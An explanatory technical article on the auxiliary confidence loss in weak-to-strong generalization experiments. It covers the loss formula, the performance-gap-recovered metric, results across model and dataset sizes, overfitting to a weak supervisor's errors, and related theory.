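# Where the auxiliary confidence loss helps, does nothing or hurts in weak-to-strong experiments

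## What is the auxiliary confidence loss, and how is its effect measured?

The auxiliary confidence loss is a method for training a neural network on labels that contain mistakes. Ordinary training moves the network's predictions towards the labels, right or wrong. The confidence loss adds a second term that strengthens the network's existing predictions, even where the labels contradict them. OpenAI researchers introduced it in December 2023 for labels written by a weaker AI model. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), reported a large gain from it on language classification, but slightly worse results than ordinary training when the network was small. Later work on openly available models has found smaller and less certain effects.

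### The weak-to-strong set-up

Developers steer language models by having people rate their outputs and then reinforcing the highly rated ones in training. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. A reviewer who cannot follow a million lines of intricate code cannot say whether it is safe to run, and may label it wrongly. This problem motivated the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test in 2023, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

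The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers take a small pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of text, and finetune it (train it further) on true labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. The student's training never includes the true ones.
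3. They finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task under perfect supervision.

For language classification, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets into yes-or-no items. A multiple-choice question became several items, each asking whether one candidate answer was correct. They balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half, and had it label the second half for the student, so that the supervisor had not seen the true answers to the examples it labelled. The labels are soft, meaning that each is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, such as 0.7.

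The baseline throughout is naive finetuning, in which the student trains on these soft labels with the ordinary loss alone. A student that reproduced its supervisor perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, so EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with public models, concluded that the student must not become too good at predicting its labels. The hope is that pretraining lets the student do better than its supervisor. If the larger model has already learned most of what the task requires, the weak labels only have to indicate which task the researchers want, and they can do that even with a fair number of errors.

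Burns and colleagues named two differences between the stand-in and the real problem, and both could make the experimental results look better than they would be on the real problem. First, future models will be pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing and may easily learn to imitate human errors, whereas nothing in a large model's pretraining teaches it to imitate a small model's errors. Second, the pretraining text already contains people answering questions much like the test questions. There would be no such examples for knowledge beyond the human level, so it might be harder to draw out.

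Researchers still use the set-up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weak one, with the weak model again standing in for human supervisors.

### The loss

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to take the task from the labels and leave the supervisor's errors behind. Their loss for a single yes-or-no item is

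L = (1 − alpha) · CE(f, f_w) + alpha · CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability of yes and f_w is the supervisor's soft label. The hardened prediction h is the student's own probability turned into a plain answer: 1 if f lies above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Alpha is the weight on the student's own answer, and setting it to 0 gives back naive finetuning. CE stands for cross-entropy, the standard penalty in classification, which for a prediction f and a target y is

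CE(f, y) = −[y · log f + (1 − y) · log(1 − f)]

For a given target this penalty is smallest when f equals y. The target enters the expression only as a multiplier, so two cross-entropies with weights that sum to 1 collapse into one cross-entropy against an averaged target:

L = CE(f, (1 − alpha) · f_w + alpha · h)

The second form is easier to understand: the student trains on a label that combines the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction, so the combined label changes as the student's predictions change.

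The idea predates large language models. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, used the same mixture for image recognition, blending each noisy label with the network's current top prediction. They reasoned that a wrong label tends to conflict with what the network has learned from similar images, so the network can discount such labels as it improves. But they warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

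Hardening makes the added term push the student towards certainty. Suppose the student's probability is 0.2. If the target used 0.2 as a fixed number, the student's prediction would already match its own part of the target, so that part would not push the prediction in either direction. Rounding 0.2 down to 0 pushes the prediction towards 0. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the conference version of the same paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) list two other ways they tried to reward certainty: a penalty on entropy (a measure of how undecided a prediction is) and a reward for squared distance from 0.5. In finetuning, both generally did less well than the loss above. They also saw negative results from such losses on heavily imbalanced data.

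### One item, worked through

Suppose the supervisor's probability of yes for an item is 0.7, the student's is 0.2, and the threshold is near 0.5. The student's hardened prediction is 0, so the mixed target is (1 − alpha) × 0.7.

| Alpha | Target for this item | Supervisor probability needed to put the target above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.7 | above 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | above 0.625 |
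| 0.5 | 0.35 | none is high enough |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | none is high enough |

Under naive finetuning the target is 0.7, and training pushes the student from no towards yes. At alpha 0.2 the target still favours yes, because 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56, and it would do so for any supervisor probability above 0.625 (0.5 divided by 0.8). At alpha 0.5, even a supervisor label of 1.0 gives a target of exactly 0.5, and any lower label gives a target that favours the student's no. Likewise, if the student's hardened prediction is 1, no supervisor label can bring the target below 0.5 once alpha reaches 0.5.

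The weak label still has some effect at that point. For cross-entropy, the push on the student's raw score is proportional to the distance between prediction and target. That distance is 0.5 under naive finetuning and 0.15 at alpha 0.5, so training at alpha 0.5 still raises the student's probability, but with three tenths of the force and only towards 0.35. At alpha 0.75 the target is 0.175, just below the student's 0.2, so the push is slightly downwards. Training on other examples can also change the student's answer on this item, because all items share the same network weights. If that raises the student's probability above the threshold, the hardened prediction then counts towards yes.

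The formula does not depend on whether the supervisor or the student is right. If the true answer is no, the edited label removes most of the supervisor's error, but if the true answer is yes, the same edit moves a correct label toward the student's mistake. The loss can therefore help only where the student is right often enough on the items where the two models disagree.

### Threshold, warm-up and maximum weight

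Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one training step, so that exactly half of the student's probabilities fell above it. With their batches of 32, this gave 16 hardened predictions of yes and 16 of no. If they had fixed the threshold at 0.5, a student that began by giving most items a probability above 0.5 would have had most of its predictions hardened to yes, and further training would have pushed it further toward yes.

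The rule would give even a perfect student about two wrong hardened predictions per batch on average, because a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset contains exactly 16 true yes items only about one time in seven. The rule also gives the student information that naive finetuning does not, namely that half the answers are yes. Part of any gain could come from that information rather than from confidence. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets, but significantly improved results in a few settings. They also note that it is practical only for classification with a small number of classes, which is a limitation for a task like chess.

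Alpha rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate early in training, which is sensible because the student has not yet learned what the task is. Alpha reaches 0.5 after about 13% of training for the largest students and after 20% for the others. From then on, a weak label cannot move its own item's target to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's hardened prediction.

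The two maxima complicate comparisons across model sizes because the largest students differ from the rest in both size and how heavily their own answers count. A larger gain for them is therefore not purely an effect of size.

Other implementations have changed these settings, so groups that disagree about "the confidence loss" may not have run quite the same loss. OpenAI's public code, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), uses a default maximum weight of 0.5 and a warm-up over the first 10% of training. The weight climbs only to 0.05 during the warm-up and then jumps to 0.5. The code also sets the threshold so that the share of yes answers among the student's hardened predictions matches the supervisor's average label in the batch, which suits unbalanced data better than a fixed share of half. OpenAI warns in its notes that the settings differ from the paper's, though it reports qualitatively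 similar results with large gaps in model size and several seeds (repeated runs with different random choices). EleutherAI used an alpha of 0.5 and took the median of the student's latest 32 predictions as the threshold.

### Performance gap recovered, and what counts as help

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across tasks. Five extra points mean a good deal where supervisor and ceiling stand ten points apart, and much less where they stand forty apart. Burns and colleagues therefore express the student's accuracy as a fraction of the available gap, which they call the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

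PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it falls below its supervisor. The ratio is meaningless when the ceiling is no higher than the supervisor, and OpenAI's plotting code leaves such pairs out. It is also very sensitive when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5, so chance variation between runs can look like a large effect.

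Researchers still use PGR, though on newer models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it to score every training method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of Anthropic's 2026 project. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, the best of which scored 0.23. The best method the AI agents found scored 0.97.

The effect of the confidence loss is the difference in performance between two students, one trained with the added term and one without it, that share the same pretrained model, weak labels and test set. Because both students have the same supervisor and ceiling, the difference in their PGR is the difference in their accuracy divided by the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. A high PGR alone doesn't show that the loss had any effect, since naive finetuning often produces a positive PGR without it.

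With the supervisor still at 60% and the ceiling at 90%, a naive student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.5. If the student trained with the confidence loss scores 84%, its PGR is 0.8, and the loss helps. If it scores 72%, its PGR is 0.4, and the loss hurts, even though this student still beats its supervisor by 12 points. The loss does nothing if the two students differ by no more than repeated runs of the same method would. If nobody has published the comparison for a task, the effect on that task is an open question rather than a null result. In the original study's headline result, the loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 with naive finetuning to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between student and supervisor.

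PGR values are harder to compare across studies because researchers calculate them with different metrics and test data. Burns and colleagues used accuracy on language classification. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen yes item above a randomly chosen no item, which depends on how the model ranks the items and not on the cutoff between yes and no. Wen and colleagues included test data from sources other than the training data. The same student could get a noticeably different PGR under each of these choices, so comparing the two students within one study is safer.

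## How much did it help on language classification in the original study?

Burns and colleagues reported that the auxiliary confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for one pairing of models, the smallest supervisor with the largest student. The benefit varies with the sizes of both models and with the dataset.

### Datasets, models and training

The 22 datasets were standard benchmarks by 2023. Some test reading comprehension (BoolQ, DREAM, QuAIL) or common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa). In others, the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a review or tweet is positive (SST-2, Twitter Sentiment), or whether one text follows from another (ANLI). Four come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements.

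The researchers converted these datasets into balanced yes-or-no tasks. In ANLI, a text can follow from another, contradict it or do neither, so they merged the last two answers. Where one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items from the larger class until the two were equal. When they divided a dataset between supervisor and student, they kept items that share a question or passage in the same half, so that the supervisor never labelled an item closely related to one it had trained on.

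All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with no training beyond pretraining. They share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and differ mainly in size and in pretraining compute, which spans seven orders of magnitude, with GPT-4 at the top. The series doesn't include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so when Burns and colleagues write of a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, they mean a model of roughly that ability. To make a classifier, they replaced the output layer, which normally scores every word-piece in the vocabulary, with one that gives two scores. They initialized the new layer with the pretrained weights for "0" and "1".

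Each model trained for two epochs, or passes through its data. For students trained on weak labels, the researchers stopped early based on accuracy against the supervisor's labels on a held-out validation set. This favours the point in training where the student agrees most with its supervisor, which may not be where it is most accurate. True labels would have been a better guide, but someone supervising a model stronger than themselves would not have any.

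### Results by size of student and supervisor

The headline number comes from a pairing with a compute ratio of about ten million. In the earlier example of a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a PGR of 25% would put the student at 67.5% and a PGR of 80% would put it at 84%, so the loss would cut the student's errors from 32.5% of items to 16%. In their December 2023 announcement, Burns and colleagues placed a GPT-4 student trained this way "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" on these tasks. In the paper's abstract, they described it slightly more generously, as close to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest public model at the time and is now several generations old.

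The size of the gain depends on which of the paper's baselines one uses. In the results section, Burns and colleagues report that naive finetuning recovers about 25% of the performance gap with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and in a caption near the end they give about 20% for the same tasks. In the introduction, however, they write that GPT-4 trained naively on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovers about half of the gap. They put recovery with the confidence loss near 80% in all three places, so the gain is about 55 percentage points over the 25% baseline but only about 30 over the introduction's. The GPT-2-level supervisor may not be the smallest model in the series, and naive finetuning recovers more of the gap with larger supervisors, but they don't explain the difference. The 25% figure is safer to cite because the paper specifies exactly which supervisor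 and student it describes.

Burns and colleagues give no number for the harm to smaller students. They describe it only as "slightly worse" and plot the curves without printing the values.

EleutherAI tried to read the middle of that plot by estimating where its own pair of models, a student with 8 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.5 billion, would fall on it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so the group assumed about 2 trillion parameters. It also assumed that training data grows in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On these assumptions, the student has (8/2000)² of GPT-4's compute, or about one part in 60,000, and the supervisor has (0.5/2000)², or one part in 16 million. EleutherAI judged that the loss does not seem to have a large effect in that region of the plot.

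Both assumptions are rough, so the position could be off by a good deal. A supervisor of that size is near the bottom of OpenAI's range, about as weak as the one in the headline result. The confidence loss changes PGR little when the student has roughly 250 times the supervisor's compute, but adds about 55 points when the student is GPT-4. A large gain evidently requires a very large student, even when the supervisor is very weak.

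| Supervisor | Student | Maximum alpha | Median PGR, naive finetuning | Median PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | GPT-4 | 0.75 | about 25% | nearly 80% |
| Larger | Largest students | 0.75 | often above 50% | plotted, no figure stated |
| About 0.5 billion parameters | About 8 billion parameters | 0.5 | close to the loss (EleutherAI's reading) | close to naive |
| Various | Smaller students | 0.5 | slightly higher | slightly lower |

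The second row concerns how the gain changes as the supervisor improves. Naive finetuning already does better with a stronger supervisor, and its PGR is often above 50% for the largest students. Raising PGR from there to 100% would add less than 50 points, so the 55-point rise cannot recur in those cases.

The gain in plain accuracy shrinks even faster as the supervisor gets stronger, because the gap to close is also narrower. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling is 90% and the naive student recovers half of the gap, scoring 85%. A perfect method could then add only five points, whereas the confidence loss added 16.5 points in the earlier example, where the supervisor scored 60%.

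### Results by dataset

All of these figures are medians over 22 datasets. Burns and colleagues also plot accuracy against student size for each dataset, comparing naive finetuning, the confidence loss and training on true labels. They report that the loss improves results dramatically on most datasets. On many, the student recovers nearly all of the strong model's performance, even with the smallest supervisors. On some, the loss helps little or hurts. They don't give counts for "most", "many" or "some".

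A median PGR near 80% means that at least 11 of the 22 datasets had a PGR at or above the median. It doesn't show how far below the median the others fell, and some of their PGRs could be negative.

A rise in the median also doesn't show that a typical dataset rose by that amount, because the dataset in the middle can change between methods. Suppose three datasets have naive PGRs of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.9, and the loss changes them to 0.8, 0.85 and 0.2. The median rises from 0.25 to 0.8, as in the headline result, but the third dataset loses 0.7. Burns and colleagues describe dramatic improvement on most datasets, so a pattern this extreme is unlikely in their data, but we couldn't rule it out from the two medians alone.

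The range of accuracy also differs between datasets. One panel's accuracy axis runs only from 80% to 90%, while several others run from 50% to 90%. When the range is narrow, PGR can change a lot even if very few answers change. Using the median limits this problem, since one extreme value cannot move it far.

Burns and colleagues report that the loss gave little help or lowered accuracy when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and on datasets with inverse scaling, where accuracy eventually falls as models grow even though they train on true labels. On those datasets, the larger model's own predictions are worse than a smaller model's, so the loss, which strengthens those predictions, helps less.

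For confidentiality, OpenAI replaced the dataset names with numbers in a random order. Each dataset keeps its number from plot to plot, so a reader can follow dataset 12 through the paper but cannot tell whether it contains science questions or moral dilemmas. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can see whether the failures cluster in one kind of task, and a researcher who repeats the experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions, cannot look up the original SciQ result.

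The main text presents eight panels as a representative sample, but six of them show datasets from the group of eight (numbers 5 to 12) used to tune the methods. The full set of 22 is better evidence of how the loss does on a dataset that nobody tuned it for. At least 11 datasets reach the median and only eight were used for tuning, so at least three of the other 14 reach it too, and the true number may well be higher.

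### Comparison with few-shot prompting

Naive finetuning is the natural baseline, but few-shot prompting is another way to get a model to do a task, and it takes less compute. The model sees a handful of worked examples in its prompt and then answers a new question, with no change to its weights. Burns and colleagues tried this with five examples on seven of the tasks. They printed the prompts, so the names of these seven are public: CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ, Social IQa, and the deontology, justice and virtue parts of ETHICS. They report only averages over the seven.

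With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, accuracy was poor at most model sizes but improved drastically for the largest models, where prompting was competitive with finetuning on true labels on many tasks. Accuracy dropped when the weak supervisor labeled the examples instead, and stronger supervisors gave better results. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time gets two of the five labels wrong on average, and gets all five right in only about 8% of prompts.

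For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. Burns and colleagues report that for small and intermediate students, finetuning with the confidence loss was significantly better than prompting.

The headline gain looks somewhat less impressive because a very large model prompted with five unreliable examples, with no training on the task, does about as well as the same model finetuned for two passes on half a dataset of unreliable labels. Naive finetuning is therefore an easy baseline to beat at the sizes where the confidence loss beats it by most. Wherever prompting beats naive finetuning, the confidence loss has a smaller lead over prompting than over naive finetuning. However, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" notes that the models may have seen many of these tasks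 in some form during pretraining, and conjectures that this helps prompting more than finetuning. Prompting might compare less well on tasks with no such exposure.

### Does a wider gap produce a bigger gain?

A common reading of these results is that the loss helps more when the gap between student and supervisor is larger. Burns and colleagues describe them in much the same way, though they sometimes refer to small students rather than small gaps. The two overlap heavily, because a student near the bottom of the size range has no supervisor much smaller than itself.

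Keeping GPT-4 as the student while weakening the supervisor partly separates them. Alpha stays at 0.75, so any change in the results comes from the supervisor. The largest reported gain comes with the weakest supervisor, in line with the common reading, but part of that pattern is arithmetic. With the smallest supervisor, the loss removes 55 of the 75 points that separate the naive student from its ceiling, or about 73% of the shortfall. If it removed the same share with a better supervisor, where naive PGR is already 50%, PGR would rise to about 87%, a gain of 37 points. The gain would be smaller even though the loss was equally good at closing the remaining gap.

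If EleutherAI's placement is about right, the effect grows from very little to about 55 points as the student gets larger while the supervisor stays near the bottom of the range. This is the stronger evidence for the common reading, but alpha also rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for the largest students, so some of their extra gain could come from the heavier weight rather than their size.

The bias could also go in the other direction, because a heavier weight should magnify harm as well as help. If the researchers had used 0.75 for every student, the slight harm to small students might have been worse, which would have made the contrast between small and large students sharper than the published one. Using 0.5 for every student might have reduced the gain for the largest students and weakened the contrast.

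Burns and colleagues did not publish results for GPT-4 at a maximum alpha of 0.5 or for a mid-sized student at 0.75. Those two runs would go a long way towards showing how much of the gain with GPT-4 comes from its higher alpha. Students below the size cut-off all share an alpha of 0.5, so the weight cannot explain any growth in the gain among them. But the paper doesn't state where the cut-off lies, so readers can't tell how much of the curve is unaffected by the change in alpha. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of their tuning, so they should not have arrived at 0.75 by trying values on GPT-4 and keeping the best. OpenAI's public code uses a default maximum of 0.5, and its notes still report qualitatively similar results at large gaps, which hints that the gain doesn't depend on the higher weight, although those results are on other models.

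*Vision Superalignment* (2024), which applies weak-to-strong training to image models, argues that the weight alpha is a weakness of the method because it needs manual tuning and its effect varies with the context. The paper proposes calculating the balance between the two loss terms from each input instead. If the best alpha does vary with the context, comparing model sizes at a single alpha would favour some sizes over others, and a fair comparison would test several values at every size.

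The loss does badly on the datasets with inverse scaling, where a student can have a million times its supervisor's compute and still know less about the task. The common reading is that the loss helps when the gap between student and supervisor is large. These results count against that reading if "gap" means compute, but fit it well if "gap" means ability on the task, which is narrow or even reversed on these datasets. The second version is more plausible but harder to use, because measuring how far a student could outdo its supervisor on a task requires true labels, and weak supervisors are used when those labels are unavailable.

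## Why would it help most when the student is far stronger than the supervisor?

A student that is far stronger than its supervisor tends to do well early in training and then get worse. It first learns from the weak labels which task the researchers want, and with further training it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found evidence that the confidence loss makes the student slower to learn those mistakes. A student only slightly stronger than its supervisor has little accuracy to lose by learning them, so the confidence loss can't help it much.

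### Learning the task, then the errors

A large pretrained student can already do much of the task, and most of the weak labels are right, so the easiest way to fit them is to do the task correctly. The student's accuracy therefore rises quickly and passes the supervisor's. By then, most of the remaining training error comes from items that the supervisor labelled wrongly. The student can reduce this error only by learning to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, which makes it give fewer correct answers.

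Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, naive finetuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. A student can learn the supervisor's systematic errors from examples it sees only once, whereas ordinary overfitting means memorising particular examples over repeated passes. The student's accuracy can therefore start to fall within the first epoch. In their reward modelling runs, accuracy typically rose throughout training when the gap between student and supervisor was small. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. They saw the same pattern in language classification, where the student's PGR peaked about 15 points above its final value.

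Two theoretical papers help explain why a student can get a mislabelled item right. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the key condition is that wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours, from which a student can learn the right answer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) builds a small mathematical model in which this happens. Each item contains noise and two signals, each of which is either easy or hard to learn. The supervisor can use only the easy signals, so it guesses on items that have none. Many items contain one signal of each kind, and the supervisor labels these correctly using the easy one. The student learns the hard signals from these items, and can then answer the items on which its supervisor guesses.

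Oh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the student at some point early in training gives the true answer on every training item, including the mislabelled ones. They didn't prove that its accuracy then declines, but they observed this in a simulation with 20,000 items and a supervisor that was 85% accurate. The student reached near-perfect accuracy, then became less accurate as training continued. The decline isn't inevitable, since with 2,000 items the student ended up fitting the weak labels and still beat its supervisor.

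They attribute the decline to mislabelled items, which come to dominate training. Suppose the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. A correct label of 1 pushes this up with a force of 0.05, the distance between prediction and target. A wrong label of 0 pushes it down with a force of 0.95, so one wrong label outweighs 18 correct ones. If one label in ten is wrong and the items are similar enough for their pushes to add up, the net push is downwards, because the nine correct labels together push up with a force of only 0.45.

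The confidence loss weakens the downward push from the mislabelled item. At alpha 0.75, the item's target is 0.75 instead of 0, so the push is only 0.20. The nine correct labels still push upwards with 0.45, so the student keeps its answer. This last step follows from the formula, not from the theorem by Oh and colleagues, who leave the confidence loss to future work.

The warm-up gives the student time to learn the task, but if it lasts too long, the student will already have absorbed the supervisor's errors. In the original two-epoch runs, it ended after 0.4 of an epoch. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

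### How much of the gain comes from less overfitting?

Burns and colleagues compared their usual rule for when to stop training, which relies on the weak labels, with one that used the true labels. When the student was far stronger than the supervisor, using the true labels added about 15 points of PGR under naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The student trained with the loss evidently stopped much closer to its best performance. Both figures may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

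Less overfitting also can't be the whole explanation. In the headline result, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the naive student had fallen 15 points from its peak and the student trained with the confidence loss had fallen 5, they would have peaked near 40% and 85%. Stopping both at their peaks would then have removed only about 10 of the 55 points between them. This estimate is rough, since medians don't add up exactly and the stopping figures cover a range of wide gaps between supervisor and student, but the remaining difference is large.

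The loss must therefore also raise the peak, plausibly because the two phases overlap. A naive student learns some of the label errors while it is still learning the task, so even at its peak it performs worse than it could with cleaner labels. The confidence loss starts to correct the labels during this period. The balanced threshold may also help.

Weak labels also hold back newer models. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Naive finetuning recovered 7% of the gap. They then sampled ten answers per question from the supervisor and kept only the questions it answered consistently, which raised the share recovered to 99%. Accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the supervisor and ceiling were less than six points apart.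 This filter is a different remedy from the confidence loss, and it also changes which questions the student sees, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced overfitting alone.

### Agreement with the supervisor

Student-supervisor agreement is another measure of imitation. Burns and colleagues found that under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement on the supervisor's correct answers cannot exceed that accuracy, so the student must also have copied some mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement significantly, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong.

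In an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no items, the supervisor is right on 600, and the two students are 67.5% and 84% accurate, as in the earlier example.

| | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor's 600 correct answers | 570 | 570 |
| Copies the supervisor's 400 mistakes | 295 | 130 |
| Total agreement | 86.5% | 70% |
| Student's accuracy | 67.5% | 84% |

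In the second column, the student agrees with the true answers more often than with the labels it trained on. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few of the settings where the loss worked best. On questions with two answers, this happens exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

The agreement results are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they may seem. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. So any method that raises accuracy a lot must make the student copy fewer mistakes, however it works, unless the student had been rejecting many correct labels before. The results do show that the loss didn't make the student reject correct and incorrect labels alike.

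Total agreement is even harder to interpret. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that agreement fell as student size increased under the confidence loss but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under naive finetuning, and treats the fall as a sign of better generalization. But agreement also falls when a student makes new mistakes, so the fall counts in the method's favour only if accuracy rises too.

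In the original study, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors even without the confidence loss. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit any labels, including wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data.

The finding that overfitting is worst at wide gaps is consistent with large students copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, because overfitting is measured from the student's own peak and copying is counted at the end of training. If the supervisor gets 400 questions wrong, a large student might answer 240 of them correctly at its peak and 120 after further training, while a small one might go from 40 to 30. The large student still copies fewer mistakes, 280 against 370, but it has lost 120 correct answers and the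 small one only 10. The confidence loss can therefore preserve more correct answers in the large student.

### When does keeping the student's answer pay?

On tasks with two possible answers, the confidence loss improves accuracy only if the student is right on more than half of the disputed answers that the loss preserves. The loss protects right and wrong answers alike, so it can keep student answers that naive finetuning would have switched to the supervisor's. One of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so compared with naive finetuning, each kept answer adds one correct item if the student was right and removes one if it was wrong.

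For disputes as a whole, the break-even point depends on the accuracy of the two models. Let s be the student's accuracy at the point where the loss begins to protect its answers, w the supervisor's accuracy, and d the share of items on which they disagree. The student's share of correct answers among the disputes is

q = 1/2 + (s − w) / (2d)

This is above one half exactly when the student is more accurate than the supervisor. The next table applies it to 1,000 items, assuming that naive finetuning switches 60% of disputed answers to the supervisor's answer and the confidence loss switches 20%. These rates are invented and are the same for right and wrong answers.

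| Correct items out of 1,000 | Wide gap | Narrow gap, student slightly ahead | Narrow gap, student slightly behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Student before any switching | 850 | 820 | 790 |
| Student on the disputed items | 300 of 350 | 70 of 120 | 55 of 120 |
| Student after naive finetuning | 700 | 808 | 796 |
| Student after the confidence loss | 800 | 816 | 792 |
| Effect of the loss | +100 | +8 | −4 |

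At the wide gap, the confidence loss keeps 140 answers that naive finetuning would have switched. Of these, 120 are right and 20 are wrong, for a net gain of 100 correct answers. In the last column, it keeps 48 such answers, of which 22 are right and 26 are wrong, so it ends up with 4 fewer correct answers than naive finetuning.

When the gap is narrow, the student can easily be slightly behind the supervisor. The supervisor has finished training on true labels, but a student of similar size has trained on only a fraction of an epoch of weak labels when alpha approaches its maximum. If the student is still learning the task then, the loss reinforces answers that more training would have corrected.

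The example also reproduces the pattern in the original results, with large gains at wide gaps and slight harm for small students. Models of similar ability disagree on few items and are right in a similar share of those cases, so keeping the answers of the model that is right less often lowers accuracy only slightly. With a ceiling of 83% in the last column, that loss of four items in 1,000 still amounts to 13 points of PGR. On the datasets with inverse scaling, even a very large student can belong in the last column.

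The weakest assumption here is that the student switches its right and wrong answers at equal rates. A student that kept mostly its right answers could gain even if it was less accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student at 60% that reaches 75% after training on labels from a supervisor at 70%. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right on items the other gets wrong. The supervisor would be right in most of their disagreements, so the student would do worse by keeping all its answers. To gain, it has to keep the answers where it knows better and adopt the supervisor's on the rest.

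The confidence loss makes that selection crudely, because hardening treats a probability of 0.51 just like one of 0.99. If the supervisor's label is 0.2 and the student's probability is 0.51, the target at alpha 0.5 is 0.6, which raises the student's prediction. *Trust Functions* (2026) addresses the selection directly by training a function on a model's internal activations to estimate which weak labels are correct.

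### Why disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain

Several theorems tie a student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor, which might seem to justify a loss that encourages disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the original version for regression, where the answers are numbers and the error is the average squared difference:

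student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. The theorem assumes that the student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. This holds when researchers train only a model's last linear layer. The theorem also assumes that the set contains the true function and that the student fits the weak labels as well as any function in the set can. A second version adds error terms to allow for a finite sample and a true function slightly outside the set.

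The student must be the best fit to the supervisor's answers, which rules out forced disagreement. For example, suppose two equally common items both have a true value of 1, and the student can only give the same number for both. The supervisor answers 1.6 and 0.8, so its mean squared error is 0.20. The student's best fit is the average, 1.2, which has an error of 0.04. Its misfit with the supervisor is 0.16, equal to the reduction in error.

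Moving the student from this best fit to either 1.0 or 1.4 raises the misfit to 0.20, but the student's error falls to 0 at 1.0 and rises to 0.16 at 1.4. We therefore can't tell from the increase in misfit whether the student has moved towards the truth. In the theorem, misfit is the disagreement that remains when the student fits the labels as well as it can. Charikar and colleagues point out that their training objective has no regularization term, which excludes additions such as the confidence loss.

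Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy. Their student minimises a divergence with student and supervisor swapped relative to ordinary training, so the guarantee covers neither naive finetuning nor the confidence loss. It also concerns cross-entropy, so accuracy may not improve. In experiments with GPT-2 models on four language datasets, larger students had more misfit and lower test error, as the theory suggests. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, partly because even students trained on true labels couldn't match the target exactly.

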